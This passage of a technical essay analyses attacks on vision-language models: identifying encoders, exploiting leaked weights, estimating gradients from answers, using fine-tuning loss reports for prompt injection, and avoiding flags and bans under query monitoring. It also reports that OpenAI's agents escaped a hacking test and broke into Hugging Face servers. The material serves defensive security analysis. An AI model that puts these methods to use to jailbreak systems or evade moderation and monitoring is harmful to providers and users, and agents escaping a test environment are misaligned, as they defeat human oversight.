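A company that builds on an open model may prefer not to admit it. Researchers have developed fingerprinting methods to detect this, mainly for enforcing licences. *Fingerprinting Multimodal Large Language Models* (Huang, Tong and Chen, 2026) compared several of these methods on 154 models from 19 architectures, including fine-tuned, compressed and merged versions.

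AttnPrint measures how strongly the words in a prompt draw on different parts of a picture at each layer of a model. It keeps only the broad patterns, which fine-tuning changes least, and compares them between models. Given one pair of related models and one unrelated pair, it would rank the related pair as more similar 99% of the time. But it requires access to a model's internal computations, which outsiders don't have for a closed product.

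The three methods that used only a model's answers ranked such pairs correctly 56% to 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. With a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of unrelated pairs, the best of them detected 34% of related ones. If an attacker used it to compare a closed model with 30 open ones, one of which was its base, the method would probably miss the base, and nearly half of the models it flagged would be unrelated.

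These methods also have trouble seeing past the language model. Qwen3-VL-8B and InternVL3.5-8B come from different developers but use the same language model, and the three answer-based methods gave them similarity scores between 0.96 and 0.999. None of the methods tries to determine which encoder a system contains. (Huang and colleagues also present a test for whether one model learned from another's answers, but a model can do that without containing any of the other's weights.)

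An attacker may be able to identify an encoder more directly, by attacking it. In the VEAttack tests, images optimized against CLIP nearly destroyed the captions of models with that exact encoder and barely affected most of the others. An attacker could optimize slightly altered images against each popular public encoder and see which set confuses the closed product. This approach is extrapolated from tests on open models, and its results would need careful interpretation. MiniGPT-4 lost 43% of its caption score to images optimized against an encoder it doesn't contain, so only a very large effect from a small change to the image would suggest a match. A failed attack wouldn't rule out a version of the encoder that the developer had trained further.

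Attackers also don't need to be certain which encoder a system uses. If they guess wrong, they waste only a few images and can try another encoder, so a developer gains little by hiding the name of a public encoder whose weights it hasn't changed.

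## Leaked, stolen and copied weights

Weights that a developer keeps private can also get out if an intruder steals them or somebody with access leaks them. A competitor can imitate the model by training another one on its answers. An attacker with the stolen weights can compute the exact gradient on the real model. The attacker can then run the optimization on rented hardware, where the developer sees no queries and has no account to suspend, and upload an image only once it works.

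The computation could be cheap. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the US research organization RAND, estimates that running a model like GPT-4 costs under half a cent per 1,000 tokens. Computing a gradient takes roughly three times as much work as running the model on the same text. Suppose an attacker takes 500 steps, as many as Schaeffer and colleagues needed on any single open VLM, and each step covers eight requests of 1,000 tokens. The attack would then process 4 million tokens and cost about $60. A frontier model might need far more steps, and the attacker would have to rent machines that can hold terabytes of weights. But a criminal group could afford the attack even if it cost a hundred times as much, or about $6,000.

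The developer can't recall leaked weights. It can only change the model it serves until the stolen weights no longer match. Parts of the product may stay secret after the leak, because the weights don't include any resizing of uploads, hidden prompt added before the user's question or filtering of answers. But an attacker can optimize an image over many guesses about these hidden parts, much as UltraBreak does with shifts and rotations.

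### What each kind of leak is worth

Someone who steals a whole model has little need for a jailbreak image on their own copy, since further training can remove the model's refusals. RAND describes abusing a stolen model without restrictions or monitoring as "eminently feasible". The image is useful against copies that other people run. A user who can't afford the hardware to run the model can attach the image to a request to the official product, and an attacker can plant it on a web page that someone else's agent will read. Images designed to make a model misperceive what they show always target someone else's system, because deceiving one's own copy of a moderation model achieves nothing.

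The thief may also get only part of the model, or an old version of it. Earlier sections' results suggest what each would be worth:

| What leaks | Jailbreak images | Misperception images |
|---|---|---|
| All current weights | Worked on every open VLM that Schaeffer and colleagues attacked | Should work with changes that are very hard to see |
| The current encoder only | Sharing an encoder was not enough in most tests | Ruined descriptions on open VLMs at budgets of 2 and 4 |
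| An older checkpoint with the same encoder | Partial success, fading with further training | As useful as the current encoder |
| An older checkpoint with a different encoder | Probably little success | Untested, but the old encoder may be a better surrogate than CLIP |

A single old checkpoint is much less useful for jailbreaking than the current weights, but a thief may get more than one. Developers save many checkpoints during training and often keep them together. A thief with several could optimize one image on all of them. Schaeffer and colleagues got their strongest transfer with a similar method, using near-copies. Old checkpoints therefore need the same protection as the model in service. RAND lists extra, less secure copies of sensitive data among the ways attackers reach weights.

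A full leak would remove more protection against jailbreak images than against misperception images. Without the weights, attackers using jailbreak images have gained at most a few extra answers per hundred requests from the strongest closed models, so nearly all of a white-box attack's success would be due to the leak. Misperception attacks already succeed more than half the time on those models, although they have to change the picture more than white-box attacks would.

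### What has leaked so far

As of 2024, RAND knew of one model, and arguably a second, whose weights had leaked permanently while it ranked among the most capable in the world. The first was LLaMA, a language model that Meta was sharing with approved researchers in 2023 when somebody posted the weights online. The second was a Mistral model that appeared online as Miqu in January 2024. Mistral's chief executive confirmed the leak and blamed an employee of a customer with early access. Neither model took images. In both cases the weights had already left the developer's servers, so the leaks are better evidence about the risk of sharing weights with partners than about theft from a closed service.

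No theft or leak of a frontier VLM's weights seems to have become public in 2026. But in July, OpenAI's agents escaped a test of their hacking ability and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts models and datasets. *OpenAI's Models Were Already Breaking Rules* (International Business Times, 2026) reports that the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and reached hundreds of stored secrets in OpenAI's own systems. ITPro's *An ‘unprecedented cyber incident’* lists internal datasets and user credentials, but not weights, among the material exposed at Hugging Face. Attackers can use stolen credentials to try to reach weights.

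The lack of confirmed thefts is weak evidence that none has happened. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said the vast majority of advanced state operations they knew of never became public. A government that stole a model to study it or prepare attacks on it would have good reason to keep the theft secret.

### How hard the weights are to steal

RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts and compiled 38 ways to steal weights, from unpatched software and stolen passwords to bribery and armed break-ins. They then defined five security levels by the attackers that a system at each level can probably stop:

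| Level | Attackers it can probably stop | Examples of added measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted attacks | Multifactor authentication, access logs |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | Weights kept only on servers, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Access only through software that makes copying harder |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state groups | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave |
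| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Storage on a completely isolated network |

RAND judged in 2024 that no organization could yet achieve SL5, and that doing so would probably require help from national security agencies. The experts broadly agreed that insiders are a significant source of risk, and SL2 doesn't cover them. Some experts insisted that no more than a few dozen people should be able to access the weights, while others thought reducing access that far was unnecessary or unworkable.

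RAND expects the size of frontier models to help defenders, because copying terabytes is easier to notice or prevent. That advantage may not extend to the vision encoder, which is the part that matters most for misperception attacks. The encoder in Gemma 3 has about 417 million weights, or roughly 0.8 gigabytes at 16 bits each. Suppose a closed model takes up 2 terabytes and contains an encoder of that size. If a limit on outgoing data made the whole model take a year to copy, the encoder would still take less than four hours. The experts were already divided on whether such limits work.

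The laboratories' public statements contain little that outsiders can check. VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights* quotes OpenAI as saying that it offers its most capable models through an API "so the model weights, source code, and other sensitive information remain controlled". In 2023 Anthropic and OpenAI published frameworks that tie safety requirements, including security, to how dangerous a model is. RAND noted the following year that such frameworks had not yet set out concrete plans for security measures. In a later report on protecting research insights, RAND wrote that most frontier developers "might already be implementing" the measures for the lower levels. This is a cautious guess about the industry, so a customer can't use it to judge whether a particular laboratory would stop a determined insider.

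### Reading weights out of the answers

An attacker may not need to break in to get some of a model's weights. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues recovered the last layer of two OpenAI language models using only ordinary paid access (*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, 2024).

A language model ends by multiplying an internal vector $g(p)$, computed from the prompt $p$, by a matrix $W$. The result is a list of scores called logits, one for every token in the vocabulary:

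$$z = W\, g(p)$$

The vocabulary may contain 100,000 tokens while $g(p)$ has only a few thousand numbers, so the logits can't vary freely. Suppose a toy model has three tokens and an internal vector $(a, b)$, and its logits are $a$, $b$ and $a+b$. One prompt gives (2, 3, 5) and another gives (1, −4, −3). Someone who sees only the logits will soon notice that the third is always the sum of the first two. They can then conclude that the internal vector has two numbers, and they also learn how the rows of $W$ relate to each other.

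Carlini and colleagues did the same with thousands of prompts. They stacked the logits into a matrix $Q$, whose rank (the number of independent directions) equals the length of the internal vector. A standard decomposition of $Q$ then gives $W$ multiplied by an unknown invertible matrix. The unknown matrix is unavoidable because, as explained earlier, re-encoding a model's internal vectors need not change its outputs.

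OpenAI's API didn't return all the logits. It gave log-probabilities for the five likeliest tokens, and it let customers add a bias $B$ to the logits of tokens they chose. The researchers used a large bias to push four tokens at a time into the top five, alongside the likeliest token $R$. If $y_i$ and $y_R$ are the reported log-probabilities, then

$$z_i - z_R = y_i - y_R - B$$

Each query therefore revealed four logits relative to $R$, and about 25,000 queries would cover a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens for one prompt. Recovering the whole layer cost $4 for OpenAI's ada model and $12 for babbage. For one version of GPT-3.5, the researchers measured only the length of the internal vector, for about $200, and estimated that recovering the full layer would cost about $2,000. OpenAI confirmed the results.

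OpenAI and Google then changed their APIs to block the attack or make it more expensive. Carlini and colleagues had suggested, among other defences, not letting customers use the bias and the log-probabilities in the same query, because using both made the attack ten times cheaper.

The stolen layer is of little use for an image attack because it lies at the opposite end of the model from the pixels, and the gradient also depends on every layer in between. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to steal more than one layer. Older methods can copy small networks almost exactly by changing the inputs slightly and observing the outputs. The researchers list several reasons why these methods don't scale to language models, starting with the fact that an attacker can't change a word by a tiny amount. That obstacle is lower for a VLM, which also accepts pixels that can be changed slightly, but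 the others remain: attention layers that the methods can't handle, outputs of limited precision and far too many weights.

Extraction is a more serious threat to a simpler product, such as a moderation service that puts one private layer on top of a public encoder. If the encoder describes each picture $x$ with a vector $v(x)$ of 1,024 numbers, the service's score is

$$s(x) = w^\top v(x) + b$$

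The attacker can compute $v(x)$ locally, which leaves 1,025 unknowns: the 1,024 numbers in $w$ and the constant $b$. If the service reports exact scores, 1,025 sufficiently varied pictures give enough equations to solve for all of them. The attacker then has white-box access to the whole system. Carlini and colleagues mention a 2021 attack by Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues that similarly extracts a private final layer on a public encoder. A service that returned only "allowed" or "blocked" would reveal much less per query.

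### Models trained on another model's answers

Distillation copies a model's behaviour instead of its weights. A developer collects a stronger model's answers and trains its own model to give similar ones. Laboratories routinely do this with their own models to make cheaper versions, but in 2026 American companies and officials accused competitors of doing it secretly and on a large scale.

In February, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold over 16 million exchanges with Claude. One access reseller ran more than 20,000 accounts at once. Kundu's *Anthropic accuses China's Alibaba of stealing Claude's AI capabilities* describes a June letter to two US senators in which Anthropic attributed another 28.8 million conversations to Alibaba. By September,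 Anthropic had attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation*. The same article reports that three US security agencies named six Chinese companies in an advisory, and that China's Ministry of Commerce replied that the claims were "groundless and legally unsound". The figures come from Anthropic, which competes with the companies it accuses.

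EconoTimes also reports Anthropic's claim that new safeguards cut the data distillers can collect by 90% to 99%. Such safeguards protect the capabilities Anthropic sells. They may also hinder image attacks, but only if a distilled copy is a good surrogate for the original model, and there are several reasons to doubt that it is.

Carlini and colleagues distinguish two aims in copying a model. A copy has high accuracy if it performs as well as the original on some task, and high fidelity if it gives nearly the same output for every input. A competitor needs only accuracy, but an attacker who uses the copy as a surrogate needs fidelity on altered images, which a competitor has no reason to collect.

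The two-pixel model from the first section, whose score is $0.3x_1 - 0.1x_2 - 17$, shows the difference. If the two pixels are always equal in ordinary pictures, a copy with the score $0.1x_1 + 0.1x_2 - 17$ matches the original on all of them. But an attacker who follows the copy's gradient raises both pixels, which has only half the effect of raising the first and lowering the second. A copy with the score $-0.1x_1 + 0.3x_2 - 17$ also matches on every ordinary picture, but following its gradient pushes the original's score in exactly the wrong direction. The attacker can't tell which copy is the better surrogate from any number of ordinary pictures. Querying the original with altered pictures would reveal it, but that is a query-based attack, which the next section covers.

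Anthropic says that models distilled in this way are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. If the copy already complies with a harmful request, the jailbreak loss is close to its minimum and the gradient is close to zero, so an attacker who optimizes on the copy learns almost nothing about overcoming the original's refusals.

The campaigns also concentrated on text. Anthropic says that all three February campaigns targeted reasoning, tool use or coding, and it lists computer vision only among Moonshot's targets. In July a White House official claimed that Moonshot had used Anthropic's Fable model to develop Kimi K3, whose weights anyone can download. Researchers quickly objected that evidence was lacking (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*). There are also doubts that Fable had been available long enough to be the main source of K3's abilities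 (Hamit, 2026, *White House accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing US technology*).

The Insider's *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3* reports that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, found that Kimi K3 identified itself as Claude in a significant share of its answers. This suggests that K3's training data included text written by Claude, but it is not evidence that K3 processes images as Claude does.

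Nobody seems to have published a direct test of whether images optimized on a distilled VLM transfer to the original. The closest evidence suggests that jailbreak images would transfer poorly. In Schaeffer and colleagues' tests, they failed to transfer even between VLMs that started from identical components but were trained differently. A competitor's copy would normally have a different encoder, connector and language model. Images optimized to cause misperception would probably transfer better, but CLIP encoders already work for making them, so the copy would help an attacker only if it worked better.

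### How long a leak stays useful

Suppose a closed VLM has a 5% chance of leaking in any year. That number is an assumption for the sake of the example, since nobody knows the real rate. Over two years the chance of at least one leak is

$$1 - (1 - 0.05)^2 = 0.0975$$

or about 9.8%. Retraining the model doesn't lower this chance, but it can shorten the time for which stolen weights match the ones in service. If leaks are equally likely at any moment, a version that stays in service for $T$ years has an expected exposure of

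$$T - \frac{1 - e^{-\lambda T}}{\lambda}, \qquad \lambda = -\ln 0.95 \approx 0.051$$

The results for two years of service, assuming that each replacement makes the old weights useless, are:

| Weights replaced | Average exposure after a leak | Expected exposure, counting the chance of no leak |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 371 days | 36 days |
| After one year | 184 days | 18 days |
| Every six months | 92 days | 9 days |

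Halving the interval between versions halves exposure, even if the developer never discovers the theft. This matters because, according to RAND, most advanced intrusions go undiscovered for years. A developer that does discover a theft can replace the weights early, though retraining a frontier model may take months.

Making the old weights useless is the hard part. If the developer retrains only the language model, the stolen encoder still matches, so misperception images stay in the table's first row no matter how many new versions are released. Jailbreak images may also keep working, since Wang and colleagues' attack still worked after fine-tuning had changed the encoder of a Qwen2-VL model. The developer would therefore do better to train a new encoder from a different starting point than to fine-tune the old one, and would then have to retrain at least the connector to work with it.

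Schaeffer and colleagues' result with one-stage and two-stage training suggests that developers could defend against jailbreaks more cheaply by keeping the components and retraining the connection between them with a different procedure. The evidence is one comparison between small models, and the researchers did not test images designed to survive such a change. Retraining the connection would also not protect against misperception, because the attacker would still have the real encoder.

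If a developer replaces a leaked encoder with a completely new one, attackers who want the model to misperceive an image can go back to building their attacks on open surrogate models. Images made this way still fool GPT-6 Astra most of the time at a perturbation budget of 16, but seldom at a budget of 4. Replacing the encoder therefore mainly forces attackers to make larger changes to the picture, which people and automated checks are more likely to notice.

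## Attacks that use only the model's answers

An attacker without any model's weights, even a surrogate's, can still estimate a closed model's gradient from its answers. This works in principle on any model that reports the probability of a given answer, but it can take a very large number of queries.

### Measuring a gradient from outside

The two-pixel model from the first section gives the answer the attacker wants with a probability of 12% for the image (100, 150). Suppose the attacker can see the probabilities but not the weights. Raising the first pixel by one level gives 15.4%, and lowering it by one gives 9.1%. The loss $-\log p$ is 1.87 with the pixel raised and 2.40 with it lowered. Half the difference, −0.26, is the gradient's entry for the first pixel. Two more queries give +0.09 for the second pixel. Both entries match those computed from the weights.

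This method (central differences) takes two queries for every pixel value. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so one full gradient takes 301,056 queries. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, 2026) estimates a price of about $0.00127 per query for GPT-5. At that price, one gradient would cost about $380 and an attack of 500 steps about $190,000. The previous section's estimate for an attacker with stolen weights was $60.

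Simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation (SPSA) changes all the pixels at once and needs only two queries per estimate:

$$\hat g_i = \frac{f(x+h\Delta) - f(x-h\Delta)}{2h\,\Delta_i}$$

Here $x$ is the current image, $f$ is the loss, which the attacker works out from the model's reply, and $h$ is the size of the change. $\Delta$ is a random list with one entry, +1 or −1, for every pixel value, and $\hat g_i$ is the estimated gradient for pixel value $i$. The numerator is the same for every $i$, so two queries are enough to estimate the gradient for the whole image.

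In the two-pixel model, suppose $h$ is 1 and $\Delta$ is (+1, −1). The attacker submits (101, 149) and (99, 151) and gets the estimate (−0.35, +0.35), which has the right signs but the wrong sizes. If $\Delta$ is (+1, +1), the estimate is (−0.18, −0.18), which has the wrong sign for the second pixel. The average of the two estimates is (−0.26, +0.09), which is the true gradient.

The averaging works because, for small $h$,

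$$\hat g_i \approx g_i + \sum_{j\neq i} g_j\,\frac{\Delta_j}{\Delta_i}$$

The sum averages to zero over many random choices of $\Delta$, but in a single estimate it mixes the effects of 150,527 other pixel values into the one the attacker wants. The estimate always points along $\Delta$ or directly against it, and the cosine between a random direction and the true gradient is typically only $1/\sqrt{150{,}528}$, or about 0.0026.

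Averaging $k$ SPSA estimates for an image of $d$ values raises the cosine with the true gradient to roughly $\sqrt{k/(k+d)}$. A thousand directions, which take 2,000 queries, give about 0.08. With 301,056 queries the cosine would reach 0.71, whereas using the same number to change the pixel values one at a time would give the gradient exactly. SPSA therefore gets no more information from each query, but it lets the attacker adjust the image after every two queries, and many small steps in a slightly better than random direction can add up.

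### Searching fewer directions

An attacker can save queries by changing pixels in groups. If each 16-by-16 square of the image changes as a unit, there are only 588 values to change, and central differences take 1,176 queries. A random direction among those 588 values has a typical cosine of 0.041 with the part of the gradient that such squares can express. If the length of that part is a fraction $c$ of the full gradient's length, the cosine with the full gradient is $0.041c$. Real gradients contain a lot of fine detail, so $c$ may be small, but the coarse search beats the unrestricted one as long as $c$ is more than 1/16.

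Attacks on image classifiers have gained a lot from changing pixels in groups. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, compared several attacks that use only a classifier's final decision. RayS, which changes whole rectangles of pixels together, needed a median of 328 queries to fool a classifier of everyday photographs with changes of about 8 levels. HopSkipJump, which estimates gradients from random directions, needed 3,591.

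A surrogate model's gradient can reduce the number of queries even further. If its cosine similarity with the closed model's gradient is just 0.1, an attacker without the surrogate would need about 1,500 random directions, or 3,000 queries, to do as well. An attacker with ten surrogates could use 20 queries, two per surrogate, to measure how the closed model's output changes along each gradient, then combine the most useful gradients.

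### Jailbreak images without gradients

In *Crafting Adversarial Inputs for Large Vision-Language Models Using Black-Box Optimization* (January 2026), Guan, Jin and Wang used SPSA to make jailbreak images. They attacked InstructBLIP, LLaVA and MiniGPT-4, three open VLMs that they ran on their own hardware and treated as closed. They did not test a commercial API.

The paper gives the budget as 50,000 forward passes (runs of the model) in one place and as 50,000 iterations in another, compared with 5,000 for a white-box attack. Each iteration compares two images, so 50,000 iterations would take at least 100,000 runs. With no limit on how much the image could change, people who read the answers judged that the attack succeeded on 83% of 100 held-out harmful requests to InstructBLIP, 73% to LLaVA and 60% to MiniGPT-4.

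The paper doesn't report success rates without an attack for those 100 requests, but it does for the 40 instructions that Qi and colleagues had used. LLaVA's compliance with instructions about violence and crime rose from 15% without an attack to 63% at a budget of 16 and 90% with no limit. Its compliance with instructions about threats to humanity barely changed at a budget of 16 (from 44.0% to 44.4%) but reached 70% with no limit.

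Other results cast doubt on whether the optimization caused the whole effect. When LLaVA continued openings chosen to provoke toxic text, 9% of its answers were toxic with an ordinary picture and 60% to 62% with an attack image. The rate stayed in that range whichever of the three models Guan and colleagues had optimized the image on, and whether the budget was 16 or unlimited. An image optimized on LLaVA should work better on LLaVA than one optimized on another model. The loss also fluctuated throughout the attack instead of falling steadily. Perhaps any sufficiently noisy picture would have had a similar effect. A test with random noise of the same strength could settle this.

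The attack would be harder against a commercial service because, as Debenedetti and colleagues point out, these services accept ordinary image files, in which every pixel value is a whole number of levels. Guan and colleagues' test changes appear to be around a fortieth of one level, so both test images would usually round to the same file and the attacker would learn nothing from comparing them. Larger test changes avoid this problem but measure the gradient less accurately.

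### What the interface reveals

SPSA also needs probabilities that many closed models don't return. Guan and colleagues' loss depends on the probability of harmful sentences they chose in advance, including sentences the model would almost never write. *Fun-tuning* (Labunets, Pandya and colleagues, 2025) reported that Cohere and GooseAI returned the log-probability of every possible next token, OpenAI returned those of the 20 most likely, and some other providers returned none. If a model is about to refuse, the first token of a compliant answer may not be among the 20 most likely, so the attacker can't measure its probability.

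An attacker who sees only text can estimate a probability by asking the same question repeatedly. In the two-pixel model, the attacker would have to distinguish 9.1% from 15.4%. Making that difference twice as large as its random error takes about 210 answers per image, so comparing two images takes about 420 queries instead of two. A well-defended VLM might comply with a harmful request only once in a thousand attempts, in which case even 420 queries would usually produce no compliant answer. If the model always gives its most likely answer, two nearly identical images will usually get identical text.

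An attacker who sees only the model's text answers can track progress more easily when trying to make it misdescribe an image than when trying to make it comply with a request it refuses. A description can change gradually, from "a poster on a wall" to "a poster in front of some hills" to "a landscape", and the attacker can score each version by its similarity to the target description. Refusals tend to read the same whatever the image, so the attacker can learn little from them about which images are closer to working.

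Attackers can get a blocked poster past a moderation service even if the service answers only "allowed" or "blocked". They start with a version so noisy that the service allows it, then remove as much noise as they can while it still passes. The first attack of this type needed over 100,000 queries to find small changes reliably, and later ones cut that by a factor of ten to a thousand.

This approach doesn't help with jailbreaks, because the attacker would have to start with an image that already makes the model comply. A jailbreak image can look like noise, so an attacker who had one wouldn't need to refine it.

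### Loss values from a fine-tuning service

A provider may hide probabilities in its main product and expose them in another. Some sell fine-tuning, in which a customer uploads inputs with the desired answers and the provider trains a private version of its model on them. The service reports the training loss so customers can check whether training is working. Labunets and colleagues realized that the model would barely change if they set the learning rate (how far each training step moves the weights) close to zero. The reported loss would then measure how unlikely the original model was to give an answer they had chosen.

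Their experiments on Google's Gemini service suggested that the reported loss was roughly

$$L_{\text{reported}} = K(x) - \log p(y \mid x)$$

where $x$ is the input, $y$ is the chosen answer and $K(x)$ is an unknown amount that depends on the input. An attacker compares different inputs, so $K(x)$ adds noise to every comparison. For long answers the second term dominates and the noise matters little. For short ones, the input with the lowest reported loss was usually among the best candidates, though not always the best.

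Google's service also shuffled the examples before reporting their losses, but it used the same order every time for a dataset of a given size. Labunets and colleagues worked out that order by submitting increasingly garbled versions of one answer. The loss should rise steadily with the garbling, so they could match each reported loss to a version. They estimate that they got over 90% of the positions right.

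They used the losses for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides an instruction in a document that someone else's model will read. The algorithm chose text to place around each hidden instruction, testing 1,000 candidates in each of 90 fine-tuning jobs. To check that the losses mattered, they also ran it with random numbers in place of the losses. The success rates on 40 examples were:

| Model | Hidden instruction alone | Text chosen with random numbers | Text chosen with reported losses |
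|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 42.5% | 61.3% | 82.0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 27.5% | 43.8% | 65.3% |

The losses themselves added about 21 percentage points on each model. Much of the remaining gain came from trying many versions and keeping the best one for each example. Fine-tuning was free at the time, and other fees for all the attacks totaled less than $10. However, each example took about 15 hours on Gemini 1.0 Pro and 60 hours on Gemini 1.5 Flash.

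In April 2025 Google responded by blocking very small learning rates and making the service process at least four examples at a time, so customers can no longer match a reported loss to a single input. Labunets and colleagues warn that such limits also take useful control away from honest developers. They found that some other vendors' settings did not rule out a similar attack, or had not in the past.

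These experiments used only text. A service that accepted images and reported losses in the same way would supply the loss values used by SPSA, even for answers the model would refuse to give. With 1,000 images per job, estimating a full gradient by central differences would take 302 jobs, or about 50 hours on the faster Gemini model. An attacker would more likely use each job to test 500 random directions, or a few directions taken from surrogate models.

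### Adding a few queries to a transfer attack

In October 2026 Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy published VISTA, an attack that combines transfer with queries to the closed model. It makes misperception images and needs only the model's text answers. The attacker covers a small square of the picture with grey and asks the model three questions: what the picture shows, whether it contains the target content, and a leading question that encourages the model to say the content is there. The attacker repeats this for 40 squares and also asks for one description of the uncovered picture, for a total of 121 queries.

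The attacker covers regions of the image and scores each one by how much covering it changes the closed model's answers. Eight open encoders supply all the gradients, and the scores determine where the pixels may change most. The queries therefore replace only the transfer attack's guess about which regions matter to the closed model.

Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy tested the attack on 100 image pairs at a budget of 16. They also ran a version that got its region scores from Qwen3-VL, an open model, and did not query the closed model until the final test. For comparison, they ran the query-based version of AttackVLM, which estimates a gradient from text answers.

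| Closed model | AttackVLM, about 800 queries | VISTA, no queries | VISTA, 121 queries | VISTA, 121 queries, stricter scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3% | 93% | 97% | 69% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 2% | 81% | 85% | 59% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 64% | 70% | 31% |

(The main results count a similarity score of 0.3 as success, and the last column requires 0.5.)

AttackVLM did no better with queries than with transfer alone, which is roughly what the earlier calculation predicts. The images were 224 by 224 pixels, and AttackVLM spread its 800 queries over eight steps. Even if each query had tested a new direction and returned a precise number, the estimated gradient would have had a cosine of only about 0.03 with the true one.

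VISTA's queries cost between $0.15 and $0.21 per image and raised its success rate by four to six percentage points. With only 100 pictures per model, that gain could be due to chance. On Claude, for example, the 95% confidence intervals overlap, running from 54% to 73% without queries and from 60% to 78% with them. More than 121 queries brought almost no further gain.

The region scores seemed to matter on Claude, where removing them reduced the success rate from 70% to 19%. On GPT-5 it fell only from 97% to 91%. But scores from an open model's answers were nearly as good as scores from Claude's own. Nie and colleagues' O-Attack, which uses neither queries nor region scores, succeeded 82% of the time against the same Claude model, compared with 31% for VISTA under the stricter scoring, although the two tests used different pictures and different judges. Better use of surrogates may therefore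 help an attacker more than access to the closed model's answers.

### What a provider can notice

Attackers who query the model leave a record, unlike those who work only on surrogates. The simplest countermeasure is a rate limit. Debenedetti and colleagues note that X allowed 2,400 posts a day in 2023. At that rate, one account would need 125 days to measure one full gradient, but VISTA's 121 queries would use only about 5% of a day's limit.

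A provider can also suspend accounts whose uploads it recognizes as harmful. Debenedetti and colleagues argue that such flagged queries cost an attacker far more than others, and propose measuring the cost of an attack as

$$\text{cost} = Q_{\text{total}}\,c_0 + Q_{\text{flagged}}\,c_{\text{flagged}}$$

where each $Q$ is a number of queries, $c_0$ is the basic cost of any query and $c_{\text{flagged}}$ is the extra cost of one that the system flags. From the published rules of Facebook and X, they estimate that $c_{\text{flagged}}$ is 1,000 to 10,000 times $c_0$. Designers of earlier attacks had tried to reduce only the total. As a result, the system would flag at least half of their queries, and 74% of those made by RayS.

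An attacker can reduce the share of queries that get flagged by searching differently. Suppose the system flags a picture but passes an altered version, and the attacker wants to find the point between them where the verdict changes, to within a thousandth of the distance. Repeatedly halving the interval takes about 10 queries, and the system flags about half of them. Moving from the altered version toward the original in tiny steps may take 1,000 queries, but the system flags only the last. Using large steps and then small ones takes at most about 63 queries, and the system flags two of them.

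Debenedetti and colleagues tested two versions of the RayS attack on a commercial detector of sexual images, allowing visible changes of up to 32 levels. The ordinary version typically needed 225 queries, 172 of which were flagged. Their stealthier version needed 311 queries, but only 79 were flagged. Under a rule like Facebook's, which restricts an account after seven violations, they estimate that the attacker would need about 12 accounts instead of 25. These account numbers are projections, because the detector didn't ban anyone. The detector was also a classifier from 2023, and a VLM might be harder or easier to fool.

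Bans are a much bigger obstacle to making jailbreak images than to evading moderation. If a provider flagged every query in a 50,000-query attack and suspended each account after seven flags, the attacker would need over 7,000 accounts. The attacker can't avoid flags by approaching from the safe side, as is possible with moderation, because each query has to test the model's response to a harmful request or the likelihood of a harmful answer.

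Providers can also look for long series of nearly identical images. The two images in an SPSA comparison are nearly the same, and each grey square in VISTA covers only 2% of the picture, so a provider would see 40 nearly identical copies. Searching in tiny steps avoids flagged queries but produces even more near-duplicates. Debenedetti and colleagues mention two systems that monitor sequences of queries, Blacklight and one by Chen and colleagues, but did not test their stealthier attacks against either.

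Such monitoring can flag honest customers, who also submit near-duplicates, such as successive video frames or several crops of one photograph. An attacker can spread queries across many accounts, so the provider has to compare uploads between customers and keep some record of everyone's images.

Even perfect detection of attack queries would do little against misperception images, because an attacker could use the version of VISTA that sends no queries and lose only a few percentage points. Query monitoring could help more against jailbreak images on the strongest closed models, where transfer alone achieves very little. An attacker who can't steal those models' weights has to get information from their answers, so monitoring could block one of the few routes left.

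## Defences that still work when the attacker knows the model

Secret weights and query monitoring both limit what an attacker can learn about a model, so they lose value after a leak. A stronger defence would keep working against an adaptive attack, in which an attacker who has the weights and knows about the defence designs the attack to get round it.

Most defence papers report how well a few existing attacks do. If $S(a, D)$ is the success rate of attack $a$ on a model with defence $D$, and $a_0$ is an existing attack, then

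$$S(a_0, D) \;\le\; \max_a S(a, D)$$

A low number on the left says little about the right-hand side, which is what a determined attacker will aim for.

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences for image classifiers that had just been accepted at a leading conference. Seven worked by making the gradient useless to an attacker, which left the classifier's underlying weaknesses in place. Attacks adapted to these seven defences broke six completely and one partly. Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training was one of the two defences that held up.

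The two-pixel model from the first section shows what went wrong. Suppose a defender first rounds each pixel value to the nearest multiple of 10. Raising the first pixel from 100 to 101 now changes nothing, so the gradient is zero and the ordinary attack can't start. An attacker who knows about the rounding ignores it when computing the gradient. With a budget of 8 levels, the attacker changes the pixels to (108, 142), which the defence rounds to (110, 140). The model then gives the attacker's answer with 88% probability, compared with 77% without the defence.

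In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues attacked 12 recent defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection in language models, using gradients, reinforcement learning, random search and human testers. Their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. These were text attacks, but image defences equally need to be tested against attackers who adapt to them.

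### Cleaning the picture first

The cheapest defence is to process each upload before the model sees it, in the hope of destroying the attacker's pattern. All three of the groups whose attacks do best on closed models have tested this. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy used 50 pictures on each of two models. Jia and colleagues used 100 on each of six models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, and report only the average for each cleaning method. The table shows how often the attacks still succeeded:

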